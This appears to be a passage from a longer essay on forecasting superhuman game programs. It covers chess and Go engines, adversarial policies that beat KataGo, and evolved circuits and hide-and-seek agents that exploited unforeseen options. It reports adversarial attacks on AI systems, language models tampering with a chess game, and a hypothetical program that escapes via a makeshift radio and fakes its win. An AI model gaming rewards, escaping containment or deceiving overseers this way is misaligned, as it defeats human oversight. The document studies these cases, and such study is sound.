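The weak player's move probabilities leave out his belief that Deep Blue tends to choose a move when the move is good. This belief accounts for his different forecasts of the result. Arbital attributes the gap between his move probabilities and his forecasts to his limited computing power. Someone who could work out every continuation would know where each move leads, so his probabilities for the moves would determine his probabilities for the result.

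RandomBlue's strength depends on who assigns the probabilities it uses to pick its moves. If Kasparov gave the probabilities of his own moves, RandomBlue would be a formidable opponent. Someone who had solved chess could assign 100% to a correct move every time, and RandomBlue would play perfectly.

### Falling balls

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* brought up pinball, and they were right that an unpredictable path with a predictable end isn't proof of intelligence. The reply was that the odds for each bounce are enough to predict where the ball ends up. A ball that drew each bounce at random from the correct odds would reach the hole as reliably as a real one. But replacing Deep Blue's moves with random draws of the same kind, as RandomBlue does, changes the expected result.

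Other readers suggested changing the machine. If someone raises the hole or puts a barrier around it, the ball comes to rest elsewhere, whereas a driver who finds the road to the airport closed takes another road. One reader added that water won't flow a short way uphill in order to flow a long way down. A chess player accepts that kind of temporary setback when he gives up a piece to win the game later.

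Physical processes also tend to be predictable because the predictions rule out only a small share of possible outcomes. Someone who forecasts that a gas will spread through a room predicts only that its arrangement will be among the vast majority of those possible. One reader thought this amounted to knowing nothing. By contrast, the forecast that Kasparov will win excludes a huge number of possible final positions, including many that would be common if he moved at random.

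The objection does show that a predictable outcome is weak evidence of skill by itself. An observer gets better evidence by putting obstacles in the way and checking whether the system still reaches the same outcome. But a thermostat passes this test when someone opens a window, so passing shows only that the system corrects for disturbances.

### Equal odds on every legal move

The crudest forecast assigns a 5% probability to each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves. RandomBlue, a program that picked its moves using those probabilities, would play at random. As Arbital notes, the forecast is still perfectly calibrated. Yudkowsky used a similar example in 2008, with equal odds on 37 possibilities, and his readers argued about whether it counted as a forecast.

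One critic gave the example of a coin known to land heads 99% of the time. A forecaster who says 50% for heads and 50% for tails is calibrated, because half of the events he rates at 50% happen. If he changes this to 49.9% for heads and 50.1% for tails, he is badly calibrated, because 99% of the events he rates at 49.9% happen. It's odd for such a small change in the forecast to make such a large difference to his calibration.

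A defender proposed a smoother test, which compares the surprise at each result with the average surprise the forecaster expected. The two forecasts do almost equally well on this test. When the coin lands heads, the second forecaster's surprise is 1.003 bits, compared with an expected 1.000.

But some plainly wrong forecasts pass the smoother test. In the earlier example, an experiment has three possible outcomes, which occur in 60%, 30% and 10% of trials. Suppose a forecaster gives them probabilities of 57%, 19% and 24%. He expects about 1.41 bits of surprise on average and gets that amount, even though he wrongly rates the third outcome as more likely than the second.

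A forecaster who assigns equal odds to every legal move passes both tests, so the name is technically correct. The strength of the resulting RandomBlue is a more demanding standard because it depends on how much the forecaster knows about which moves are good.

### How often people find the engine's move

Tournament games give a rough idea of how often people would guess an engine's move. Someone guessing a much stronger player's move can hardly do better than look for the best move, so the moves people choose in their own games are a reasonable stand-in for their guesses.

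Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, measured players' strength by the quality of their moves instead of their results. They judged the moves using evaluations from chess programs strong enough to serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide. Nobody knows for certain which move is best, except in endings that endgame tables cover, so an engine far better than the players has to stand in for perfect play. Move quality rose smoothly with the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. A bright beginner is rated about 1000, a good club player 1600, a master 2200 and a world championship contender 2800. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, lists three leading engines at about 3530 to 3540.

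The simplest measure of agreement is the share of moves on which a player picks the engine's first choice. *CSE702 Week 3*, notes from Kenneth Regan's seminar at the University at Buffalo, also defines more generous measures. One handles ties by counting any move the engine values the same as its first choice. Another accepts any of the engine's top three moves, and a third accepts them only if they are at most half a pawn worse than the best. Regan considers this last one the best reflection of skill overall.

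In games from 2010 to 2019, the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose with the players' ratings, but along a curve instead of a straight line. The ratings themselves may partly explain the curve. The statistician Jeff Sonas had argued that ratings below 2000 were too spread out. When Regan applied Sonas's correction, which squeezes the range from 1000 to 2000 into 1400 to 2000, a straight line fitted the match rate closely. The match rate also depends on the engine and how long it searches, since two strong engines can prefer different moves.

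### Easy moves and hard moves

A single match rate combines moves that almost anyone would find with moves that hardly anyone would. Suppose that 60% of the moves in a game are easy, and that a predictor gets 90% of these right but only 20% of the others. His match rate is 62%, which looks respectable but gives little indication of how he does in difficult positions.

Regan's data on thinking time give a rough way to separate the two. He examined players rated between 2000 and 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship and converted the quality of their moves into an Elo rating. On moves that took at most ten seconds, they played at 3235 (±90), far above any human champion. On moves that took 10 to 15 minutes, they played at 1235 (±170), below the level of a good club player. Overall, they played at about 2175, close to their actual ratings.

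The quick moves weren't just memorised openings. Regan had already left out the first eight turns of each game, and leaving out the first fifteen barely changed the level, which was 3220. He found the same pattern among children in the under-8 sections of the 2024 World Cadets Championships. They had an average rating of 1596 but played at 2860 on moves that took 10 seconds or less and at 465 on moves that took 10 to 15 minutes. The children's margins of error are much wider, at about 245 points for the quick moves and 565 for the slow ones.

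Regan says that thinking is at least a bad sign, which is much more plausible than his joke that it is bad for you. Players move quickly when they see little choice, as when they have to recapture a piece, and think for a long time when they are confused. When they had to hurry, with three minutes or less on the clock, their level fell to 1540. So quick play doesn't itself produce good moves, and thinking time mostly reflects how hard the position is.

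The difficulty of guessing a move is also different from the harm a wrong move would do. Regan gives the example of a game Hans Niemann lost to Sam Shankland at the 2023 US championship. The engine's evaluation showed little immediate danger because the crisis was many moves away, so a typical choice would lose little value at once. But the next move was hard to predict because there were many choices and none was attractive.

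### Predicting weaker players

Regan's own model works in the opposite direction, using a strong engine to predict the moves of weaker human players. It estimates the probability that a player will choose each legal move, using only the engine's evaluations of those moves and three numbers that describe the player's skill.

A formula common in AI makes the probability of an inferior move a fixed fraction of the best move's probability, with the fraction depending on how much worse the move is. Regan found that this doesn't work for chess. In a simplified form of his alternative, the probability of a move is a power of the best move's probability, p₁:

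pᵢ = p₁^exp(βδᵢ)

Here δᵢ is how much worse move i is than the best move, and β sets how strongly the player responds to the difference. If the best move has one alternative, just bad enough to make the exponent 2, then p₁ + p₁² = 1, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The best move gets about 62% and the other 38%. With three equally bad alternatives, the best move gets 43% and each of the others 19%.

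Regan compares the result to a thousand-sided die, with more faces for the more likely moves. Rolling it would give a version of RandomBlue for a human player. Vinge's principle doesn't apply here, because the engine is far stronger than the people whose moves the model predicts. The model can still give only probabilities, because playing better than someone isn't enough to know which mistake he will make next.

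Chess officials can use these probabilities to look for players who secretly consult an engine. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of matching the engine's first choice on each of 200 moves, independently of the others. He should match it about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If he matches it 125 times, he is 3.54 standard deviations above expectation, and a result at least that high happens by chance about once in 5,000 cases. Real chess decisions aren't independent, and Regan corrects for this.

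Detecting cheating in chess is close to a practical use of Vinge's principle. If a player keeps matching an engine's moves far more often than his usual strength would predict, either he has become much stronger or he is getting the moves from an engine, once chance has been ruled out. Regan estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in games played in person, so a result that occurs by luck once in 5,000 cases would come from an honest player at least as often as from a cheat. He estimates that between one in 50 and one in 200 cheat online, where the same result would be much stronger evidence of cheating.

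### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn to find moves that AlphaZero prefers and people tend to miss. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind engine that learned chess by playing against itself. The published version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

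The researchers first had to find ideas in AlphaZero that people might not know. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In each position, the researchers compared the continuation that the search preferred with others that it had rated lower. At each layer of the network, a chess position corresponds to a long list of numbers, z. They looked for another list of the same length, v, such that multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results gave at least as high a score for the preferred continuation at every step t:

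v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

The plus sign marks the preferred continuation and the minus sign an inferior one. Many choices of v satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. They called v a concept. It might represent something a plan increases, such as piece activity. To find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

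They concentrated on positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in its training. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They kept the concept only if this "student" at first matched the finished program on fewer than 20% of positions that involved it, and improved on new positions after training on examples. This removed 97.6% of the concepts.

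The final filter tested for novelty. The researchers derived one set of building blocks from AlphaZero's games and another from human games, and kept a concept only if the AlphaZero set reproduced it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both filters.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player counts the repeated puzzles twice, so each player saw only about 24 to 32 different positions. The researchers never named or explained the concepts.

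| Grandmaster | Matches in 2023 version, before and after | Matches in 2025 version, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 42% | 0 of 12 → 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% → 58% | 4 of 12 → 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% → 42% | 3 of 12 → 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% → 44% | 6 of 16 → 7 of 15 |

The two versions agree except on the fourth grandmaster. The published count of seven out of 15 is 47%, while the earlier version's 44% fits seven out of 16. The published table also gives his gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 16 puzzles too. By the published counts, the four players together matched AlphaZero's move on 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards.

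In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop reached the same square, but the pawn's advance weakened the black king. White could then give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose the game. To guess AlphaZero's first move for the right reason, a player had to foresee both the pawn's advance and the sacrifice it made possible.

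Once the grandmasters had seen such plans, they could follow them and recognise the ideas as good. One described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". This suggests that AlphaZero's plans were not strongly uncontainable for these players. However, they had the program's continuations in front of them and knew that it was much stronger than they were.

### How much the grandmasters learned

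The improvement is encouraging, but the samples are very small. If a player has a steady 25% chance of solving each of 12 puzzles, luck alone will typically shift the score on one set by about 1.5 puzzles and the difference between two sets by about 2.1. Only the first grandmaster's gain of five is clearly larger than that.

After the lesson, the players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one independent observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but less certain than reported.

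A bigger weakness is that no comparison group of grandmasters studied other positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers did make that comparison for the student networks, which learned more from examples of a concept than from randomly chosen positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned from the lesson to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that players at this level already look for surprising ideas. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, which guards against choosing easier ones for the end, but such small sets could still differ in difficulty. They present the study as a proof of concept.

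The 25% starting rate also isn't an estimate of how often world champions would guess AlphaZero's moves in an ordinary game, because the researchers selected positions that involved unfamiliar ideas and left out almost everything else. The study counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero, which isn't a perfect player, so a grandmaster who found an equally good alternative would have scored nothing.

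Looking for human concepts inside a network may not help much with the hardest moves either. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its stronger play.

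### When the result becomes uncertain

People can be much more confident about who will win a chess game than about the next move, though the expected winner has shifted over time from the human to the computer. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, recalls that the International Master David Levy bet $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would beat him by 1978. Levy won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 4½–1½, though he lost one game. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½–2½, so a confident forecast of any single game in that match would have been a mistake.

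Today's gap is much larger. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points below the opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. A grandmaster rated 2800 should therefore score about 1.4 points in 100 games against an engine rated 3544. A predictor can be nearly certain that the engine will win a match, even if he can't guess its moves in difficult positions.

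Starting the engine with fewer pieces would make its win less certain. Regan's figures give a rough estimate of the handicap needed to make the game even. A player who is ahead of an equally rated opponent by the equivalent of 1.3 pawns should score about 75%, the same as a player rated 191 points higher than the opponent. If each further pawn has the same effect, a grandmaster would need about five pawns' worth of material, roughly a rook, to make up the engine's 744-point rating advantage. With a handicap of one knight, worth about three pawns, the grandmaster would score only about 15%.

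These estimates probably make the engine look too strong. Regan's curve comes from players rated around 2000, and a grandmaster is better at turning an extra piece into a win. The calculation also extends the curve well beyond 1.3 pawns, and engine ratings come mainly from games against other engines. So in a slow game, a handicap of less than a rook may be enough to make the result uncertain.

The size of an even handicap also depends on the time limit. Regan found that the quality of human play fell by about 240 points in rapid games, with 15 minutes each and ten extra seconds per move, and by about 575 points with three minutes each and two extra seconds per move. If the engine lost nothing from playing faster, the same calculation would put the even handicap at nearly seven pawns in the rapid game and nine, the value of a queen, in the faster one. So a missing knight that could leave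 the result in doubt in a slow game could make little difference in a fast one. All of this assumes that both sides only move pieces, unlike the language models that tampered with a chess game.

A handicap makes the result of a game harder to predict, but it doesn't make the engine's moves easier to guess and may make them harder to guess. An engine that starts a knight down will normally lose against perfect play, so its chances depend on the opponent's mistakes. The move most likely to cause a mistake may not be the one that loses most slowly against perfect defence. A predictor would then have to know which positions the opposing grandmaster finds difficult, as well as which moves are good.

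## Go: an unexpected winning move and unexpected losses

A Go player has far more moves to choose from than a chess player. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. The first player has 361 possible opening moves in Go and 20 in chess. Later in the game, a Go player typically has about 200 legal moves, according to Banks (2016) in Physics World, while the usual figure for chess is about 35. A forecaster who gave all 200 moves equal odds would guess the player's move 0.5% of the time and get 7.6 bits of surprise every turn.

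Go and chess differ even more in their number of positions. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. Most of them break the rules, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the number of possible boards at 10^170. It also calls Go "a googol times more complex than chess" (a googol is 10^100). If each of the 64 squares on a chessboard can be empty or hold any of the 12 kinds of piece, there are 13^64, or about 10^71, arrangements. Go has about 10^99 times as many positions as that, and most of those chess arrangements are impossible too, so a googol is a reasonable description.

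### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Chris Maddison, who contributed to the program, explained how it chose its moves. Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo combined neural networks with search, but the network that suggested its moves had learned to imitate human experts. If the search found a better move than those experts would favour, AlphaGo could play it.

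On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a Go saying that the third line gives territory and the fourth gives influence over the rest of the board. Pressing down from the fifth line lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, which players usually considered too generous. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. A Google post published after the match put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

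That figure describes human habits, not the chance that AlphaGo would play the move. AlphaGo departed from those habits because its search favoured the move. A forecaster who had used human habits to predict AlphaGo would have got log2 10,000, or 13.3, bits of surprise, almost five bits more than from giving every legal move equal odds. On most moves, though, human habits would have been a much better guide than equal odds. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and Baker and Fan note that it usually played the standard corner sequences.

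Hassabis calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Maddison was more cautious just after the match, saying that it is generally hard to tell which moves in Go are decisive. The stone's later usefulness doesn't prove that AlphaGo foresaw that position. The program could have rated the stone as generally useful, and both players then made their later moves with it on the board.

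Analysis by KataGo, a later program, is better evidence that the move was good. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. AlphaGo also judged that game better than the people watching did. Hassabis told reporters that the program had been confident of winning from the midway point, while the American Go E-Journal noted that the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead.

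### What professionals expected of the match

Professionals had also misjudged the match as a whole, which AlphaGo won 4–1. According to the University of Toronto, they had studied AlphaGo's games from October 2015, when it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and gave it a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee. Lee recalls in Google's *8 years later* that he expected to win easily.

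If AlphaGo had a 10% chance of winning each game and the games were independent, it would have had less than a 1% chance of winning the match and about one chance in 2,200 of winning at least four games. But the games weren't independent, since they all depended on how strong AlphaGo had become. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that it would win every game and a 90% chance that it would lose every game would also have given it a 10% chance in each game, but a 10% chance of winning 5–0 as well.

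The professionals' evidence was about five months old, and AlphaGo had kept training. DeepMind's own tests gave the team some confidence, but Maddison said they didn't know how strong the program now was against a player like Lee. According to the Google post, the result surprised DeepMind too. Vingean uncertainty, in which a predictor is surer of the result than of the moves, requires the predictor to know which player is better. Before the first game, most professionals wrongly thought Lee was better.

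Lee's one win came in the fourth game, from a move that AlphaGo failed to foresee. The program had rated that move, move 78, as a one-in-10,000 choice. According to the game-by-game log in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move, and Lee went on to win. The Korean commentator Song Taegon then predicted that the last game would be much closer, because Lee could now read AlphaGo better. It was close until the end, but AlphaGo won. By then, observers had become wary of calling AlphaGo's moves errors. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* describes an early move in that last game as looking like a mistake, but adds that it could have been creative and effective.

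### How people played after AlphaGo

Some of AlphaGo's ideas soon appeared in human games. Baker and Fan describe the early 3–3 invasion, in which a player enters an opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Textbooks advised against this in the opening because the standard sequence gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the standard exchanges, so it took the territory and gave up less influence. By April 2017 at least one professional had tried this in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, won a tournament game with another AlphaGo sequence that most players wouldn't have considered.

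In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They judged the quality of each move with a superhuman Go program, comparing the chance of winning after the move with the chance after the program's own choice. They counted a move as novel if nobody had played it before in their records, and gave a game a higher novelty score if its first novel move came earlier.

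Scientific American reported that decision quality stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Novelty rose sharply at the same time. *AI makes humans better*, a news item on the study, gives the share of games with innovative strategies as 62% in 2016 and 88% in 2018. Shin and colleagues found that novel moves, which had previously been worse than familiar ones on average, became associated with better decisions after superhuman programs appeared.

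Given the timing, the programs probably caused much of the improvement, though comparing periods can't rule out other causes. Also, because a program judged the moves, professionals who copied a move that programs overrate would have scored higher without playing better. This probably doesn't explain the whole measured improvement, because the programs were much stronger than the professionals.

Shin and colleagues measured how people played, not whether they could predict a program's next move. Still, the improvement in their play suggests that programs became somewhat easier to predict. A professional who had seen the early 3–3 invasion many times would expect it, whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed it. That knowledge would help less once a game left familiar sequences. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess puzzles did better on new positions with the same ideas, but that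 study was small and involved a different game.

Being more open to strange moves also makes a forecaster worse at predicting ordinary ones. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, told DeepMind that AlphaGo had made players feel that "no move is impossible to play anymore". Suppose a forecaster had given each of 100 strange moves a probability of one in 10,000, and now raises each to one in 1,000. If the program plays one of them, his surprise is 10 bits instead of 13.3. But the strange moves now total 10% probability instead of 1%, so every ordinary move surprises him by about 0.14 bits more. The change lowers his average surprise only if the program plays strange moves more than about 4% of the time.

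### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program beat KataGo almost every time but lost to human amateurs. This result contradicted a prediction that had seemed safe by 2022, that a top Go program would beat any human and any weaker program.

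KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could make only legal moves. The researchers let it feed any position into KataGo's neural network and see the output, but not the network's internal numbers. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it started winning.

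The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. KataGo passed while such stones were still in its territory, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which chose moves from its network alone and played at about the level of a top-100 European player. After the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

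Wang and colleagues repeated the training against this repaired version and got a different adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo's search depth is the number of visits, or search steps, it makes before each move. They estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

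| KataGo's visits per move | Passing repair | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | No | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | No | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | No | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits per move it still lost most of its test games. That result comes from only 50 games, so the true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Searching that much would take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

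KataGo's own forecasts of these games were badly wrong. For most of a typical loss, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

People could also learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, which would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people later used the same method against several more programs.

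Pelrine's success shows that the attack doesn't depend on having a copy of the opponent's network. The trained adversary did much worse against unfamiliar programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, and was often wrong. Pelrine understood the general idea of the ring and could adapt it.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

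In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 visits per move won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this version. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% when it used 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

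Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. For the second defence, they alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary. The resulting program usually beat all the earlier adversaries. They then attacked it with the ninth-round adversary and another they had trained separately.

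| Defended program | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input directly marked the moves the rule forbids.

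The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. This might have explained why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks also beat it. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that neither copy would create. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

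The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched deeply. The ring attack won 97.3% of games against the original version at 4,096 visits, while the best attacks on the defended versions at 65,536 visits won close to half. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make new attacks take too much computing to find. Tseng and colleagues are less hopeful and expect a solution to need significant changes in design. Attacking still takes relatively little computing, since the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of what had gone into the defended program. Human players can easily learn to defend against every version of the ring, and the differences between versions hardly matter to them.

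### Why the record was misleading

The forecast that KataGo would win was based on its games against copies of itself, other strong programs and people who were trying to play good Go. If a program wins 1,000 independent games in a row, a forecaster can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than about 0.3% of games, but only against opponents of the same kind. The adversary was a different kind of opponent, so that bound didn't apply.

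More games of the usual kind probably wouldn't have revealed the weakness. People had practised against KataGo and used it to analyse their own games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before them. Strong players had little reason to try the adversary's moves, which are legal but poor by ordinary standards and lose to any competent amateur.

A single rating for each player can't describe these results. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Any list that ranks the four from strongest to weakest gets at least one of these pairings wrong. Ratings from ordinary games would rank the adversary last and predict that it has almost no chance against KataGo.

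The forecast failed even though Go is a closed domain and the games were played within its rules. KataGo's supporters had only its record of wins, with no proof like the one for checkers. Go also has too many positions for anyone to compute a program's exploitability exactly, as the poker researchers did for their program. Training an adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and if one attack fails, a better one may still exist.

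Someone who knows about the ring attack can now forecast the result of a game better than KataGo itself. If he learns that KataGo's opponent has mastered the attack, he should usually expect the opponent to win. He can also foresee one of KataGo's errors, its failure to rescue the ring in time, although he plays far worse than KataGo and couldn't predict most of its other moves.

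## Programs that used options their designers had not listed

A chess player at a real table has options that the rulebook doesn't cover, such as bribing the opponent or swapping pieces unseen. One ordinary option on Yudkowsky's Arbital list is to choose a legal move because this particular opponent is likely to misread it. The list also includes a fantastic one, in which a program forces badly designed circuits to act as a radio, uses it to reach a wireless network, and builds a smarter program there that makes the world look as if the first program had won.

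These examples illustrate his claim that almost all real-world domains are rich, and that a superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable unless its options are extremely narrow. In a note in the unfinished entry, he considers an "Oracle", a system that only answers questions. He writes that a central difficulty is restricting the Oracle's options so drastically that its domain becomes narrow, and being sure enough of this to go ahead.

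Experiments on weaker systems can't confirm the one-in-three figure, which is about superintelligence, but they can test the more modest claim behind it, that designers' lists of options tend to be incomplete.

### The evolved radio

The radio on Yudkowsky's list has a real precedent. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted to use ten transistors and no capacitors.

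The transistors plugged into a board of electronic switches, and a computer could connect them in any combination by setting the switches. An evolutionary algorithm tried out each candidate circuit on the board, scored its output, and combined the settings of the better circuits to make the next generation. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, and f is the average frequency over 20 readings taken within two milliseconds. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest readings, so a steady signal scores better than an erratic one. A steady signal at 20 kHz would earn 80% of the frequency bonus that one at the 25 kHz target would earn.

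Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, the algorithm had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded the strength of the output separately, even if the output was only noise. He also withheld the frequency bonus below 60 Hz, so that a circuit couldn't earn it from the 50 Hz hum of the British electricity supply. The researchers had therefore foreseen one way an outside signal could be mistaken for oscillation.

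Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well in a way the researchers hadn't foreseen. When the researchers examined these circuits with an oscilloscope, they found only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. The circuits seem to have amplified radio waves from nearby PCs, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. When someone held a hand near the board, the output voltage of many of the circuits that weren't oscillating rose.

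The researchers had thought of the transistors as the working parts and the switches as a way to connect them. The evolved circuits also used the switches, the board and other equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure them, because they had been using it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

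Even the successful circuits were hard to explain. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. The circuits also didn't oscillate in simulations that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. So an engineer who checked the complete wiring diagram by simulation would have rejected a circuit that worked. This comes close to strong uncontainability, in which people can't recognise a good strategy when they see it, even though the algorithm contained no knowledge of electronics.

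Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a new sensor like this in a simulation would be practically impossible, because the programmer has to specify in advance which signals can affect the circuit. A simulation is a closed domain in that sense, but it can still surprise its programmers, because they may not foresee everything their rules allow.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained virtual players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers for 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move during the first 96 steps, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders gained a point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite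 score.

The players could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. They earned no reward simply for using boxes or ramps. Both teams learned by playing millions of games against each other, and their strategies went through six stages. The number of games for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

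| Strategy | Approximate number of games | Surprised the researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early on | No |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | 25 million | No |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million | No |
| Hiders move the ramps away and lock them | 110 million | No |
| Seekers ride on boxes | 380 million | Yes |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million | Yes |

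The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, since the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the fort. This worked because a player could move itself even when it wasn't on the ground, and if it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. OpenAI's researchers had written the environment's rules, but the company said it hadn't known that they allowed some of the strategies.

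Locking the boxes was a less remarkable discovery, since the hiders already locked the ramps. It was surprising mainly because the researchers hadn't expected the contest to go on that long.

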